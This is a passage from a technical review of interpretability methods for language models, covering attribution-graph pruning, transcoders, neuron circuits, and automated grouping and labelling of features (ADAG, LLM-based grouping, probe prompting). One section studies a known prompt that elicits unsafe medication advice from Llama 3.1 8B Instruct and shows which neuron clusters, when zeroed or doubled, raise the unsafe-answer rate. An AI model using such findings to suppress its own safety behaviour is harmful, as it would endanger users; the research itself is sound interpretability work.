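where $M$ is how much of the behaviour a set of features recovers. The step tries each borderline feature with eight of the features already chosen and raises its score if the typical synergy is positive. With this correction, 50 features matched the output probabilities about as well as 75 chosen by the basic score, which cuts the number to be labelled by a third. At budgets of 400 or more, the correction made little difference.

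A larger budget also adds features that are harder to describe. Chen and colleagues had a language model label each feature, then checked whether text written from the label alone would activate the feature. On a task about completing a Python function's documentation, the average label score for Llama fell from 0.77 with 50 features to 0.64 with 100. Doubling the budget may therefore more than double the labelling work.

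Another way to protect intermediate steps is to prune each layer separately. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which traces effects between the model's hidden states instead of its features, supports both a single threshold for the whole graph and a rule that keeps a fixed share of the total effect between each pair of layers. In the invented Dallas graph, the layer-by-layer rule would keep Texas if it were the only feature in its layer, but it would also keep nodes from layers that contribute almost nothing to the answer. Either rule can leave disconnected pieces, so the software extracts a connected part of the graph after pruning.

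### Computing only part of the graph

The algorithm described so far computes a full graph and then discards most of it. This wastes computation because each node needs its own backward pass through the model to find its incoming edges. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues instead build the graph adaptively. They start at the output, compute its incoming edges, and pick the most influential nodes found so far. They compute the edges into those nodes, update the ranking, and repeat until they reach a set number of nodes. Nodes count as errors until they are explored.

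Memory also limits graph size for open models, so Hanna and Ameisen compute edges for only the 7,500 most influential features. A graph of that size is still hard to read and needs the ordinary pruning afterwards.

Adaptive construction matters more for image generators, which work on over a thousand positions at once. *DifFRACT* allows 1,000 backward passes per graph, which takes about 40 minutes on one H100 GPU. Graphs for features in the image part of the model have a median of 10,356 nodes. Most of these nodes are copies of the same features at different positions, so the software merges them. The merged graphs have about 900 to 1,000 nodes and 270,000 to 410,000 edges. Merging preserves the total effect but can hide positive and negative effects that cancel between positions.

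Pruning at the usual thresholds of 80% and 98% then makes much less difference than in Anthropic's graphs, probably in part because the limited search and the merging have already removed most of what pruning would remove. It reduces the nodes by a factor of 2.4 and the edges by a factor of 10, and adds about four percentage points of error. Roughly 400 nodes remain, still too many to read in full. The researchers built about 150 graphs and inspected 50 to 100 nodes of each.

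### Transcoders that give shorter graphs

The choice of transcoder affects the size of the graph before any pruning. Cross-layer transcoders give shorter paths because they don't need a new feature for the same signal in every layer. For one analogy prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report that the average path from input to output has 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

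Shorter paths also have fewer steps at which error can enter. On a prompt that ends in "telephone", cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness, 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. A rough calculation accounts for the gap. If a cross-layer path keeps 80% of its strength at each step, it keeps $0.8^{2.3}$, or 60%, after 2.3 steps. A per-layer path that keeps 78% at each step keeps only 40% after 3.7 steps. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so the close match is partly luck, but the calculation shows how similar error rates can lead to very different replacement scores.

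Cross-layer transcoders are larger than per-layer transcoders and take more compute to train. With the same number of features, both have the same number of encoder weights, but a cross-layer transcoder has more decoder weights, by a factor of about half the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training takes 210 hours on one H100 for a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, and 3,844 hours for one with 5 million features on the 9B version. They found that cross-layer transcoders still performed at least as well as per-layer ones for the same training compute, because cross-layer transcoders need fewer features.

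Outside researchers initially had few tools for training cross-layer transcoders. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library that splits the features across several chips and compresses the stored training data, in one case from about 20 terabytes to 4. They trained a transcoder of about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 chip-hours. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 across this model and GPT-2. These scores are higher than Anthropic's, but the models and prompts differ, so the comparison is weak evidence about which transcoders are better.

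Using 136 chip-hours to get fewer nodes in each graph is worthwhile for someone who plans to read hundreds of graphs of the same model, but it may not be justified for a single question about a model that has no transcoder yet.

### Graphs made of neurons

A graph built from the model's own neurons needs no transcoder to approximate the MLP layers, so it has no error nodes for them. Researchers have mostly avoided neurons because they assumed that any behaviour would involve too many of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues dispute this assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

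Researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "like" over "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". To check a candidate set of neurons, they set all the others to their average values and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. About 200 neurons preserved almost all of it, which is roughly the number of sparse autoencoder features needed to do the same.

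Two changes made the sets this small. First, Arora and colleagues counted the neurons' activations inside the MLP layer instead of the layer's outputs, which earlier comparisons had used. This alone reduced the size about a hundredfold. Second, they replaced integrated gradients, which estimates a neuron's effect by averaging over several backward passes, with RelP, which needs only one. RelP holds the model's nonlinear steps constant, much as the local replacement model does.

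Even a small set of neurons can have many edges. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons to recover just over 80% of the behaviour.

On the Dallas question, the researchers kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the top five output tokens, which left 257. From these they picked out by hand 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, so this last reduction depended on their judgment about which neurons were worth reading. They sorted the 23 into six groups, which matched the groups in Anthropic's analysis of Haiku. Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's answer. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 0.5% cutoff and automates the grouping and description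 that follow.

Other evidence favours learned features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that sparse-autoencoder circuits in Gemma-2-2B averaged 226 features at one setting, while neuron circuits averaged 2,242 neurons, although the two kinds of circuit were about equally necessary and specific to their tasks. The size comparison uses a form of integrated gradients, which Arora and colleagues found to give larger neuron circuits than RelP, so the method may explain some of the gap. The two studies also use different models and tasks.

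Ameisen and colleagues likewise found that neurons did worse than either kind of transcoder on all their measures. However, they kept only neurons with activations above a threshold and set the rest to zero. Arora and colleagues object that the relevant comparison would put all the neurons through the same tracing algorithm. Neurons look like a reasonable choice when nobody has trained a transcoder for the model, but the evidence so far does not show that they leave the analyst with less to read.

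### Changing the model itself

Attention also makes graphs hard to read, because a single edge between features can pass through dozens of attention heads, the separate units that move information between positions. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of these connections by training the model further. The method adds a gate that can switch off the link between any two token positions in a head, and penalises the number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction error close to its original value.

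GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention links and the larger OLMo-7B used 0.44%, while prediction error rose only slightly. The circuits needed to explain particular tasks had up to 4 times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges between components. With so few links open, a reader can also identify which heads carry a given edge in an attribution graph.

The simpler graph describes the retrained model, which may produce the same output as the original through a different mechanism. A developer could retrain a model this way before releasing it and then analyse the released version. But an auditor who has to explain an output from an existing model would need to show that the sparse version uses the same mechanism before analysing it instead.

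## Grouping and describing features by their measured effects

After pruning, the analyst still has to label the remaining features and sort them into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the sorting in 2025. They clustered features by their decoder vectors, which determine what a feature writes into the model, and by their connections in the graph. No automated method covered the range of groups they needed, so they kept grouping by hand, which they call "inherently somewhat subjective". They did not measure how coherent their supernodes were and left readers to judge.

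Part of the difficulty is that they grouped features differently depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate. Sometimes they grouped features that were active in similar contexts, and sometimes those with similar effects on the output or similar edges. In general, they wanted the members of a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. A fixed measure of similarity cannot easily account for these changing criteria. For instance, a decoder vector is the same on every prompt, so it doesn't show that only the first letter of "digital" matters in an acronym.

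The grouping also affects the arrows between supernodes. For a source supernode $S$ and a target supernode $T$, Ameisen and colleagues compute

$$E_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} x_t \sum_{s \in S} A'_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in T} x_t},$$

where $A'_{ts}$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$, and $x_t$ is the share that comes from outside $t$'s own supernode. Suppose a Texas supernode has two features. The first gets all its input from outside, 60% of it from Dallas features. The second gets 80% of its input from the first and 10% from Dallas features. The edge from Dallas to Texas is then $(1 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.1)/1.2$, or 0.52. If the analyst left the second feature out, the edge would be 0.6.

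ADAG, a system from April 2026, automates both grouping and labelling. It compares features by what drives them and which outputs they promote on a chosen set of prompts, sorts them into clusters, and has language models describe each cluster. Patel and colleagues instead give a language model the features' descriptions and let it form the groups.

### Tracing through neurons

ADAG uses the model's own neurons as features and finds them with RelP, the tracing method of Arora and colleagues. RelP scores a neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, in a linear version of the model. This version holds constant the same steps as the local replacement model, as well as part of the activation function. Llama's activation function multiplies its input $x$ by a number $\sigma(x)$ between 0 and 1, and RelP treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant.

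A neuron in Llama is also the product of two quantities, $g$ and $u$, which would make the method count its effect twice. Multiplying each quantity by its gradient gives $gu$ both times, for a total of $2gu$. If $g=2$ and $u=3$, the neuron's value is 6, but the credit adds up to 12. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each multiplication, so that each quantity gets 3. With this correction, the scores at any layer $l$ add up to the output's logit:

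$$\sum_t \sum_d h_d^{(l,t)}\,\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial h_d^{(l,t)}} = y_k.$$

Here $h_d^{(l,t)}$ is the $d$-th number in the residual stream at token position $t$, and $y_k$ is the logit of output token $k$.

RelP can also score neurons without a second, corrupted prompt. Arora and colleagues found that their results on the sparsity of neuron circuits held when they used zero as the baseline instead. An analyst can then trace a prompt without guessing which change to it would be informative.

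### Attribution profiles

An attribution profile describes a neuron's role on a prompt with two lists of numbers. The input profile records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation. The output profile records how much the neuron raised or lowered the logit of each candidate output. Using the same rule of value times gradient, the entries for a neuron with activation $m_u$ are

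$$p_u(s) = \sum_d e_{s,d}\,\frac{\partial m_u}{\partial e_{s,d}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad q_u(k) = m_u\,\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial m_u},$$

where $e_{s,d}$ is the $d$-th number in the vector that represents input token $s$.

ADAG excludes the start-of-text marker from the input profiles because most of the attribution in later layers goes to it. Including it could make unrelated neurons look alike. Suppose one neuron has an attribution of 9 from the marker and 1 from "Dallas", and another has 9 from the marker and 1 from "capital". The cosine similarity of these profiles, which compares their directions as vectors, is 81/82 (about 0.99) with the marker and 0 without it.

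### From profiles to clusters

For each pair of neurons, ADAG has a similarity between the input profiles, $a$, and another between the output profiles, $b$. It combines them with a harmonic mean,

$$H(a,b) = \frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

and averages over the prompts in the dataset. The harmonic mean is close to the smaller of the two values when they differ a lot, so two neurons need to be similar on both sides to end up in the same cluster.

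The following profiles are invented.

| | Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | "Dallas" | 4 | 3 |
| Input | "state" | 3 | 4 |
| Output | "Austin" | 4 | 4 |
| Output | "Texas" | 3 | −3 |

All four profiles have length 5. The cosine similarity of the inputs is $(4 \times 3 + 3 \times 4)/25$, or 0.96, and the cosine similarity of the outputs is $(4 \times 4 - 3 \times 3)/25$, or 0.28. The harmonic mean is $2 \times 0.96 \times 0.28/1.24$, or 0.43, while an ordinary mean would be 0.62. These neurons respond to nearly the same words, but one makes the answer "Texas" more likely and the other makes it less likely, and the harmonic mean gives that difference more weight.

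An ordinary mean handles opposite effects worse than the harmonic mean does. If neuron 2 lowered "Austin" by 4 and "Texas" by 3, the output similarity would be −1 and the ordinary mean −0.02. Clustering needs values between 0 and 1. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 could provide them, but this would turn −0.02 into 0.49, so two neurons with exactly opposite effects would count as fairly similar. Setting negative means to zero solves this case but not milder ones, since an output similarity of −0.5 would still leave a mean of 0.23. Setting a negative output similarity to zero before taking the harmonic mean gives a result of zero, however similar the inputs are.

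ADAG next applies spectral clustering to the matrix of similarities, $\mathbf{A}$. The method uses the Laplacian $\mathbf{L} = \mathbf{D} - \mathbf{A}$, where $\mathbf{D}$ is a diagonal matrix that holds each neuron's total similarity to all the others. If each neuron $i$ gets a coordinate $v_i$, then

$$\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{L}\,\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}(v_i - v_j)^2.$$

This sum is small when similar neurons have similar coordinates. The eigenvectors of $\mathbf{L}$ with the smallest eigenvalues give such coordinates, and an ordinary clustering algorithm then groups neurons by them. ADAG uses a normalised Laplacian to adjust for neurons that resemble many others.

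ADAG's developers compared this design with alternatives that used the ordinary mean or the unnormalised Laplacian. They looked at how similar the clusters were in size, how cohesive they were, and how often they mixed neurons with opposite effects on the output. A standard measure of cohesion is the silhouette, $(b'-a')/\max(a',b')$, where $a'$ is a neuron's average distance to its own cluster and $b'$ its average distance to the nearest other one. The clusters made with the harmonic mean mixed opposite effects least often, and they were cohesive and similar in size. This addresses Anthropic's requirement that the members of a supernode push in the same direction. It does not show that the clusters match those a person would choose, the requirement that earlier automated methods failed to meet.

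Some outside evidence also supports grouping features by what they do. The project *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports that groups based on features' behaviour scored better on interpretability than geometric clusters.

### Writing and scoring the descriptions

ADAG describes each cluster twice, once for its inputs and once for its outputs. For the inputs, a language model called the explainer reads prompts with the highest-attribution tokens highlighted and describes what they have in common. For the outputs, it reads prompts with possible next tokens, each scored from −10 to 10, where a positive score means the cluster promotes the token.

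A second language model, the simulator, then sees the description without the true scores and predicts them. The quality of the description is the correlation between the predicted scores $\hat{y}$ and the true ones $y$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2 \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}.$$

Predictions that rise and fall exactly in line with the true scores have a correlation of 1, even if they are the wrong size. For example, if a cluster's true scores for "Austin", "Texas" and "The" are 8, 2 and −4, predictions of 4, 1 and −2 have a correlation of 1, though each is half the true score.

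Finally, a language model reads all the cluster descriptions and gives each cluster a label of one to three words. It marks clusters that suppress outputs, as in "not[southern capitals]". The simulator scores only the longer descriptions, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the label an analyst reads in the graph is good.

### Descriptions of the state-capitals circuit

The developers tested the descriptions on the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They took eight supernodes that people had formed in the earlier neuron study and asked an expert and the explainer to describe each from the same examples. The simulator scored both sets of descriptions. The expert's descriptions averaged 0.779 for inputs and 0.648 for outputs, and the explainer's averaged 0.774 and 0.812. The table gives the scores for each supernode, rounded to two decimals.

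| Supernode | Inputs: human | Inputs: model | Outputs: human | Outputs: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| capital | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| location | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| say a location | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| state | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |

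On inputs, the explainer did better on four supernodes and the expert did better on the other four, which included all three "say" groups. On outputs, the explainer did better on seven supernodes and tied with the expert on the eighth. A model seems to have an advantage over a person at predicting the scores of many possible next tokens.

The comparison favours the model, however, because the explainer wrote 20 descriptions of each supernode and the table shows the best score among them. If repeated descriptions of a supernode had normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 0.09, the best of 20 would on average be about 0.17 above a typical one, which is about as large as the model's lead on outputs. The developers say that going from 5 to 20 attempts substantially improved the input descriptions. A user can also make 20 attempts, so the advantage is real for someone who only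 wants good descriptions. But the comparison doesn't show that a single description by the model is as good as one by an expert. The test also used only one circuit and one expert, and people had already grouped the features.

### Automatic groups for the same questions

In a separate run, ADAG traced a whole dataset of questions about state capitals and also automated the grouping, sorting the neurons into 64 clusters. The developers tested the clusters by switching them off one at a time in the model.

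On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the cluster labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" cluster lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off "not[southern capitals]" raised "Austin" to 98.4%, which is consistent with the cluster suppressing that answer. The developers consider the labels accurate and note that the results match those of the earlier study, in which people had to pick and group the neurons.

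The clusters apply to the whole dataset, so one label can serve for many prompts. This improves on grouping each graph separately, which Ameisen and colleagues found made it hard to study how mechanisms generalise. When the correct answer was Sacramento, switching off the "capital city first token" cluster made the model output "California", at 87.1%, so the cluster seems to have the same role there.

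City clusters had less consistent effects. Removing the Dallas cluster had nearly halved the probability of "Austin", but removing the "Los Angeles California" cluster left "Sacramento" at 89.1%. On the question whose answer is Atlanta, the model preferred "Georgia", and only removing the "state name bias" cluster put "Atlanta" first, at 43.6% against 34.0% for "Georgia". The cluster's label gives a plausible explanation for the error, and an analyst could look for the same error in other prompts.

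Other labels and descriptions are less reliable. For a cluster labelled "Florida geography", the input description mentions names that include "Tucson", "Cedar" or "Birmingham", none of which suggests Florida. The label seems to come from the output description, which mentions Florida, Jacksonville and the beginning of "Tallahassee". The developers also give two sets of labels for what appear to be the same 64 clusters, and some of them differ considerably. Cluster 36 is "Los Angeles California" in one set and "state tokens" in the other, so analysts could interpret the cluster differently depending on which set they read.

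### A case of harmful medical advice

The developers also used ADAG on a question they had not analysed by hand. A known prompt sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give unsafe advice about medication. They traced more than 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 clusters. They then set each cluster to zero or doubled it on the original prompt, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge 50 answers for each setting. With no clusters changed, 28% of the answers were unsafe. The table shows six of the clusters.

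| Cluster label | Neurons | Correlation with unsafe rate across variants | Unsafe at zero | Unsafe when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 13 | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| medication safety deflection | 23 | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| urgent medication reminders | 51 | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| advice safety refusal | 17 | +0.74 | 46% | 42% |
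| safety refusal trigger | 22 | +0.56 | 28% | 66% |

With 50 answers, the standard error at 28% is about 6 percentage points. The rise to 88% without "pills safety redirect" is far larger than that, so these 13 neurons clearly affect the model's caution. Removing them also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. The fall to 20% when the developers doubled the cluster could be chance.

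The first two clusters are the most convincing because their correlations across the variants agree with what happened when the developers changed them. "Advice safety refusal" has the strongest correlation in the table, but the unsafe rate went up whether the developers removed or doubled it, so the correlation alone would have been a poor guide to which neurons control the behaviour.

Some labels would also have led an analyst to expect the wrong result. Removing "medication safety deflection" reduced unsafe answers to zero, although its label suggests that removing it would make the model less safe. Doubling "safety refusal trigger" more than doubled the unsafe rate. The developers suggest that "urgent medication reminders" matters because it helps the model follow instructions in general, which would explain why removing it also prevented unsafe answers. The same might be true of "medication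 safety deflection". Either way, an analyst needs the experiment to find out what the cluster does.

Absolute rates also depend on the judge. The researchers who discovered the prompt reported a 5.5% success rate, about a fifth of the rate here, but they used a different judge and different instructions.

### Arithmetic and a larger model

For addition, ADAG traced all 10,000 two-number sums in its dataset and sorted the neurons into 256 clusters. One cluster in the circuit for 18 + 24, labelled "sums near 42", had high attribution mainly when the sum was near 40 or 140. Another tracked whether the sum was even. These clusters fit earlier findings that models add by combining many rough rules that each narrow down the answer.

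None of the 57 clusters in this circuit changed the top answer when the developers set it to zero or doubled it. The largest drop came from removing "correct large addition", which lowered the probability of "42" to 70.3%. This is expected if many rules contribute in parallel and the others can make up for the loss of one, but it means that experiments on single clusters cannot confirm which rules the model needs. Some labels are also puzzling. For example, the cluster labeled "first operand 86" had a noticeable effect on the answer, although neither number in the sum is 86.

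The developers repeated the capitals experiment on Qwen3 32B, which is about four times as large as the Llama model. Its circuit for Dallas had 16 clusters instead of 25, and they found it cleaner overall. Removing a cluster labelled "Austin Dallas capital" reduced the probability of "Austin" from almost 100% to 2.6%, and removing "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced it to 1.0%. The developers interpret the second cluster as a general capitals cluster, which would make its label much too narrow, possibly because the labelling model is told to be as specific as possible and to make labels distinctive.

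### The choices and work that remain

ADAG clusters neurons and writes the descriptions automatically, but its user still chooses the number of clusters. The developers used 20 for medical advice, 64 for capitals and 256 for addition. Too few clusters can merge unrelated roles, and labels such as "Nebraska Kentucky" and "Delaware Wyoming" suggest this happened even with 64. More clusters would separate such pairs but give the analyst more to read.

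The user also chooses the prompts, which affects the clusters because ADAG averages similarities over the dataset. Two neurons that respond to Dallas and Houston could look alike in a dataset about states and different in one about cities. The choice is fairly easy for a set of similar questions or variants of one prompt. But someone who wants to explain a single unusual output first has to decide which other prompts are relevant, which requires some of the understanding the analysis is meant to provide.

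Analysts may even have to decide which token to explain. Qwen starts its answer with Markdown bold formatting, so the developers added that formatting to the prompt to make the city's name the next token. They also limited the displayed graph for the Dallas question to the 50 strongest edges between clusters, because the full version contained many weak clusters related to other states. Like other attribution graphs, the profiles don't show why the model attended to a particular word. The developers suggest adding this information as another basis for comparing neurons but have not done so.

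They report speed only as computing time and do not estimate the analyst hours saved. Tracing all 10,000 sums took about six hours on four H100 GPUs, or roughly nine GPU-seconds per graph, and the later steps need further calls to language models. An analyst would still have to read the result. For the Dallas question, that is 25 labelled clusters, about four times as many groups as in the average hand-annotated graph that Patel and colleagues examined.

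## Grouping features by their labels and by probe prompts

ADAG, the system by Arora and colleagues, groups neurons by their measured effects and writes the labels afterwards. Patel and colleagues instead have a language model describe each feature first and then sort the descriptions into groups, with no further measurement. Birardi and Paulo use probe prompting, which tests the features on a few short prompts and groups those that are active on the same words.

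Both methods produce labels that no person has checked. Ameisen and colleagues found in 2025 that human labels were generally more reliable than automated ones, so it matters how often the labels are wrong and how a wrong label affects the explanation.

### Sorting features by their descriptions

Patel and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B and a public set of per-layer transcoders. For each feature in the pruned graph, they gave GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, five passages on which the feature is active and lists of the output tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses. They also included the prompt under study, with instructions to use it only to settle ambiguities. GPT-5 mini returned a label of up to five words and a short elaboration.

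The instructions emphasize the difference between a feature that represents Texas and one that makes the model more likely to say "Texas". If a feature is active on content words, the label should name the concept. If it is active on words such as "of" or "in", and the same kind of word keeps following them, the label should be "say" plus a name for that kind of word. On the Dallas prompt, one feature was active on prepositions before place names and promoted Washington, Beijing and Canberra, so it was labeled "say capital city".

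GPT-5 mini then groups the features in three passes. It first reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and proposes named groups. Next it takes the remaining features, 50 at a time, and assigns each to a group or leaves it out. In the last pass it reviews the result and can rename or merge groups, move features, and drop groups unrelated to the prompt. Its input in every pass also includes the prompt and Gemma's three most likely next tokens.

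Many of the rules reflect what a careful analyst would do. The "Say Texas" group must stay separate from the "Texas" group, and a group that suppresses a concept must stay separate from both. On the Dallas prompt, other southern states may be merged into one group, but Texas stays in its own. Group names must come from the features' descriptions, not from the prompt.

The first pass must not form groups for grammatical patterns "under any circumstances". This rule keeps prepositions and punctuation out of a graph about Texas, but it could also remove what the analyst is looking for. On the prompt "The keys on the cabinet", for example, Gemma has to choose "are" over "is", and the features for plural subjects may well explain that choice.

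### Comparison with groups made by people

Patel and colleagues compared their groups with those in the 15 graphs that people had annotated for the circuit-tracer library. These graphs cover only about seven tasks. For example, three are for prompts in different languages about Michael Jordan's sport, and three are for prompts that test subject–verb agreement.

They scored each group with two tests. A language model described every feature in the group and then wrote one description of the whole group. In the feature test, a judge model was given this group description and ten feature descriptions, and had to pick the one whose feature belonged to the group. In the text test, it was given ten passages and had to pick the five on which the group's features were active.

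| Groups made by | Features grouped per graph | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Model, from the top 50 features | 26.9 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Model, from the top 100 features | 48.5 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Model, from all features | 207.5 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | not given | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | none | 10% | 50% |

The model has a large lead on the feature test partly because it grouped features by their descriptions, and the test checks whether the descriptions in a group match. A person may group two features with quite different descriptions because they do the same job on the prompt, and this lowers the person's score. Anthropic's researchers grouped the features for "digital" in an acronym this way.

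The wrong answer choices in both tests also come from ungrouped features. A person who groups 34 of about 585 features leaves out many that would have fit, and these are confusing as wrong choices. The model leaves out fewer when it works through the whole graph. This may explain some of the rise from about 82% to 93.4%, although there is no similar rise in the text test.

The text test is the fairer comparison, and people and the model scored almost equally on it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the human groups scored 81.9% and the model's groups 81.3%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the scores were 72.0% and 70.9%. So Patel and colleagues' claim that their groups are as interpretable as human ones is reasonable, but the evidence doesn't show that they are better.

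The comparison also doesn't test Anthropic's remark about labels. A language model wrote the descriptions for both sets of groups, so the tests never scored the names people had given their groups.

Some differences between the model's groups and the human annotator's are matters of taste. On a French prompt about the season after spring, the model formed a "say summer" group, while the annotator used a general group for seasons. On an analogy between countries and languages, the model separated countries, nationalities and languages, while the annotator used broader groups.

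### State capitals and arithmetic

A group can be coherent without helping to explain the answer. To test for this, Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about other countries. They checked whether the model had formed a group for the state or country that links the city to the capital. It had for 97. In two of the other three, the pruned graph contained suitable features that the model had not grouped, and in the third it contained none.

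GPT-5 mini could have used its prior knowledge that Dallas is in Texas, rather than the features in a group, to name the group "Texas". Interventions make this unlikely as a general explanation, because they show that the intermediate groups contained features that matter for the answer. Setting these features to zero lowered the probability of the right capital, and doubling them raised it, both on prompts that Gemma had answered correctly and on those it had got wrong.

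The task also closely matches the instructions, which give "say California" as an example of a good group name and tell the model to lean towards keeping neighbouring states. The 97% success rate on capitals is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work on a subject its designers had not considered.

The procedure also worked less well on Gemma's own neurons. When Patel and colleagues tried it, the model assigned only 21.6% of the neurons to groups, compared with 60.2% of transcoder features. They had to supply 150 neurons per graph to get about as many grouped units as with transcoder features. For the prompt about Burlington, only the transcoder graph had a Vermont group. ADAG's measured effects may be more useful for neurons, whose text examples often have no clear theme.

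Tests on arithmetic revealed a more basic weakness. Patel and colleagues ran the procedure on about 200 addition problems, which produced 1,885 groups. A language model sorted the group names into types.

| What the group's name refers to | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tokens, such as particular digits | 1,228 | 65% |
| Saying a number | 542 | 29% |
| A step in the arithmetic | 12 | 1% |
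| Something else | 103 | 5% |

Almost none of the group names would help an analyst understand how Gemma adds. Yet the groups scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test across 20 of these graphs. Patel and colleagues conclude that the tests measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals the structure of the computation.

Text passages are a poor source for this kind of label, as Anthropic's researchers found with their own addition features. The researchers could correct their labels using charts of sums, but GPT-5 mini does not have those charts.

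Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure also ignores each feature's layer and token position, as well as the edges between features. In the sum 60 + 16, for example, a feature for the digit 6 could be active in both numbers, but only the 6 in 16 affects the last digit of the answer. The two nodes have the same description, so the model doing the grouping has no basis for separating them. Edges would help, because they show which node feeds the features that promote the last digit. People often work backwards along the edges from the output, and so do some of the AI agents that researchers have since built to investigate graphs.

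### Choosing graphs for an analyst to read

When annotation takes little human time, researchers can search for interesting graphs before anyone has read them. Patel and colleagues did this with 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia passages, though their workshop abstract gives the number as 200. Each graph explains the model's prediction of the next word in an unfinished passage.

The judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, reads the names of the groups and a sample of the feature descriptions. It gives each graph five scores from 1 to 10, for these properties:

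- a hidden intermediate concept or a chain of reasoning steps
- several candidate answers or separate pathways at once
- concepts more abstract than the words of the prompt
- a mechanism that a knowledgeable person would not expect
- any other structure worth a researcher's attention

Of the ten graphs selected this way, Patel and colleagues found two interesting. One is for the passage "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continues with "Fork". The graph contains groups for rivers and streams, though the passage never mentions water. Further sampling gave "Fork of the Flathead River", and they suggest that Gemma was planning ahead. A simpler reading is that Gemma had recognised that highways often follow rivers, and many rivers have a North Fork. Patel and colleagues report no intervention on this graph that could decide between the two explanations.

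The other graph is for a sentence about a film that won "the Academy Award for Best", which Gemma continues with "Animated". The graph has separate feature groups for animation, documentaries and films in general, so Gemma seems to promote several award categories in parallel.

The benefit of such a search depends on how common interesting graphs are among all graphs. Suppose an analyst takes ten minutes to review a graph that already has labels and groups, or six graphs an hour. If a fifth of the selected graphs are interesting, the analyst finds 1.2 interesting graphs an hour on average. The table compares this rate with that of reading graphs at random.

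| Interesting share of all graphs | Found per hour at random | Found per hour with selection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.012 | 1.2 | 100 times |
| 1% | 0.06 | 1.2 | 20 times |
| 10% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 times |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |

At least 0.2% of the 1,000 graphs are interesting, because two were found, but nobody knows how much higher the true share is. Reading 20 randomly chosen graphs as a control would narrow it down and take a little over three hours. If a fifth of all graphs were interesting, the chance of finding none among those 20 would be only about 1%, so finding none would be good evidence that the judge helps.

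Selection can also favour mislabelled graphs, because a wrong label can make a graph look surprising. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 graphs are interesting and the judge selects 8 of them. If wrong labels make 3% of the other 990 look interesting, the judge also selects about 30 of those. About four in five of the selected graphs would then be false alarms, and the analyst would spend most of the hour ruling them out.

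The judge can also miss a mechanism if the labels hide it, as they did for addition. Its criteria come largely from earlier findings, such as the Texas step in the Dallas graph, so the search favours more examples of known mechanisms. The last two criteria leave some room for new ones.

An hour of reading can therefore produce more discoveries without helping an auditor who has to explain one particular output. The Wikipedia search would have excluded any mistake by Gemma, because Patel and colleagues kept only passages where Gemma's top prediction matched the real next word and had a probability of at most 80%.

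### How probe prompting works

Probe prompting adds new measurements of each feature before grouping the features. Birardi published a first version in November 2025, and Birardi and Paulo published a much larger study in June 2026. They also use Gemma-2-2B, but with a cross-layer transcoder of about 2.5 million features.

The first step prunes the graph by influence, with a default threshold of 95% of the total. Graphs typically have 600 to 5,000 features before pruning and 200 to 700 after, though the Dallas graph still had 1,182.

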